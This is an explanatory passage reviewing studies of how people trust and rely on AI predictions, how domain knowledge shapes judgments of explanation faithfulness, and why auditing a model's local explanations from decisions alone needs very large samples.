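The advice is sensible, but the low correlation is weaker evidence for distinguishing trust from reliance than it seems. If every participant had been 73 percent likely to accept each prediction, chance alone would have given their acceptance rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual figure was 12.5. With only 15 decisions per person, much of the variation may be noise. Noise lowers the measured correlation, so the true link between trust and reliance could be considerably stronger.

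People can also accept a prediction without trusting the AI, because those who know the subject may have reached the same answer themselves. Participants who rated their knowledge of the subject more highly reported more trust, but did not accept significantly more of the predictions.

The two-step version is meant to make people think before they see the AI's answer. It reduced overreliance in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Spillner and colleagues cite. In Spillner and colleagues' own study, it raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58 percent. A person who would otherwise have accepted half of the wrong predictions would accept about 61 percent.

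The workflow had no direct effect on reported trust, but it changed the effect of the explanations. Average trust was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without them in the two-step version, compared with 3.09 and 3.25 in the one-step version. A company that asked its staff how much they trusted the AI would therefore have had little warning that the two-step version let more errors through.

This result does not show that answering first is generally harmful. Only four predictions were wrong, everyone saw the same four, and the participants had nothing at stake. Spillner and colleagues also do not report how often people rejected correct predictions, so it is unclear whether the two-step group had become worse at spotting errors or just more willing to accept any prediction.

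### Checking the explanations themselves

When people judge a model by its explanations, they also need to know whether those explanations faithfully reflect the model's behaviour. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) found that people with relevant knowledge may pay little attention to faithfulness. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to recommend or reject imaginary models for classifying butterflies and chest X-rays, and told them that every model was 97 percent accurate. For each model, participants saw one image with a highlighted area and a score for how faithful the highlighting was.

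Participants who knew the subject tended to recommend models whose highlighting matched what they knew, even when the models' scores were very low. Laypeople tended to follow the scores, though not all of those results were statistically significant. A little knowledge was enough to produce the preference for matching highlighting, since students who had just learned to tell male from female butterflies behaved much like doctors looking at X-rays.

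A very low score means that the highlighting shows almost nothing about how the model works. The highlighting is therefore no reason to recommend the model, even if the highlighted area looks sensible, or to reject it, since a poor explanation can accompany a good prediction.

A model's owner can calculate such a score by feeding the model many altered inputs, but outsiders usually cannot. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider a company that screens job applications with a model and might invent explanations to make its decisions look fair. A regulator or a group of applicants collects many decisions and their explanations, and tries to work out whether the explanations describe the model.

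The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model's decisions within a region of similar cases. For example, the rule might be that the model rejects applicants with less than two years' experience and no degree. To test the rule, the checker needs other applicants in that region and can then count how often the model's decisions differ from it.

The number of cases needed depends on the size of the regions. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses. If λ is one in 10,000, a sample of 5,000 applicants will contain, on average, half an applicant from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a checker can succeed with a number of cases on the order of:

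1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here, an explanation counts as bad if the share of disagreements within a region exceeds γ. ε₁ is the leeway in applying that limit, and ε₂ is the error allowed in the estimated share of bad explanations. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it gives only the rough scale. If γ and ε₁ are both 0.1 and the smallest region holds 1 percent of the population, the second term is one million.

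They also prove that no checking method can do much better in general. For any method, there is some model and set of explanations for which a sample much smaller than about 1/λ gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. This is a worst case, so checking may be easier for a particular model.

The regions can be extremely small when the model uses many features. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any straight-line rule within a ball around the point either disagrees with the model at least a sixth of the time or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is about one case in 1.2 billion.

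These results assume that the model has two possible answers, that the cases are a random sample, and that the checker sees only the decisions and explanations for those cases. They don't cover explanations based on Shapley values, a common way of dividing credit for a prediction among the input features, because these explanations don't specify a region or a rule. A checker who could query the model freely or inspect its parameters might need far less data, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend giving independent checkers more access.

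The theorems do not limit how well anyone can measure a model's accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires only a random sample of predictions and the right answers, and the sample size needed does not depend on how many features the model uses. Checking an explanation requires only the model's own decisions, not the right answers, so a hiring model that rejected every good applicant could pass the check if its explanations accurately described which applicants it rejected.
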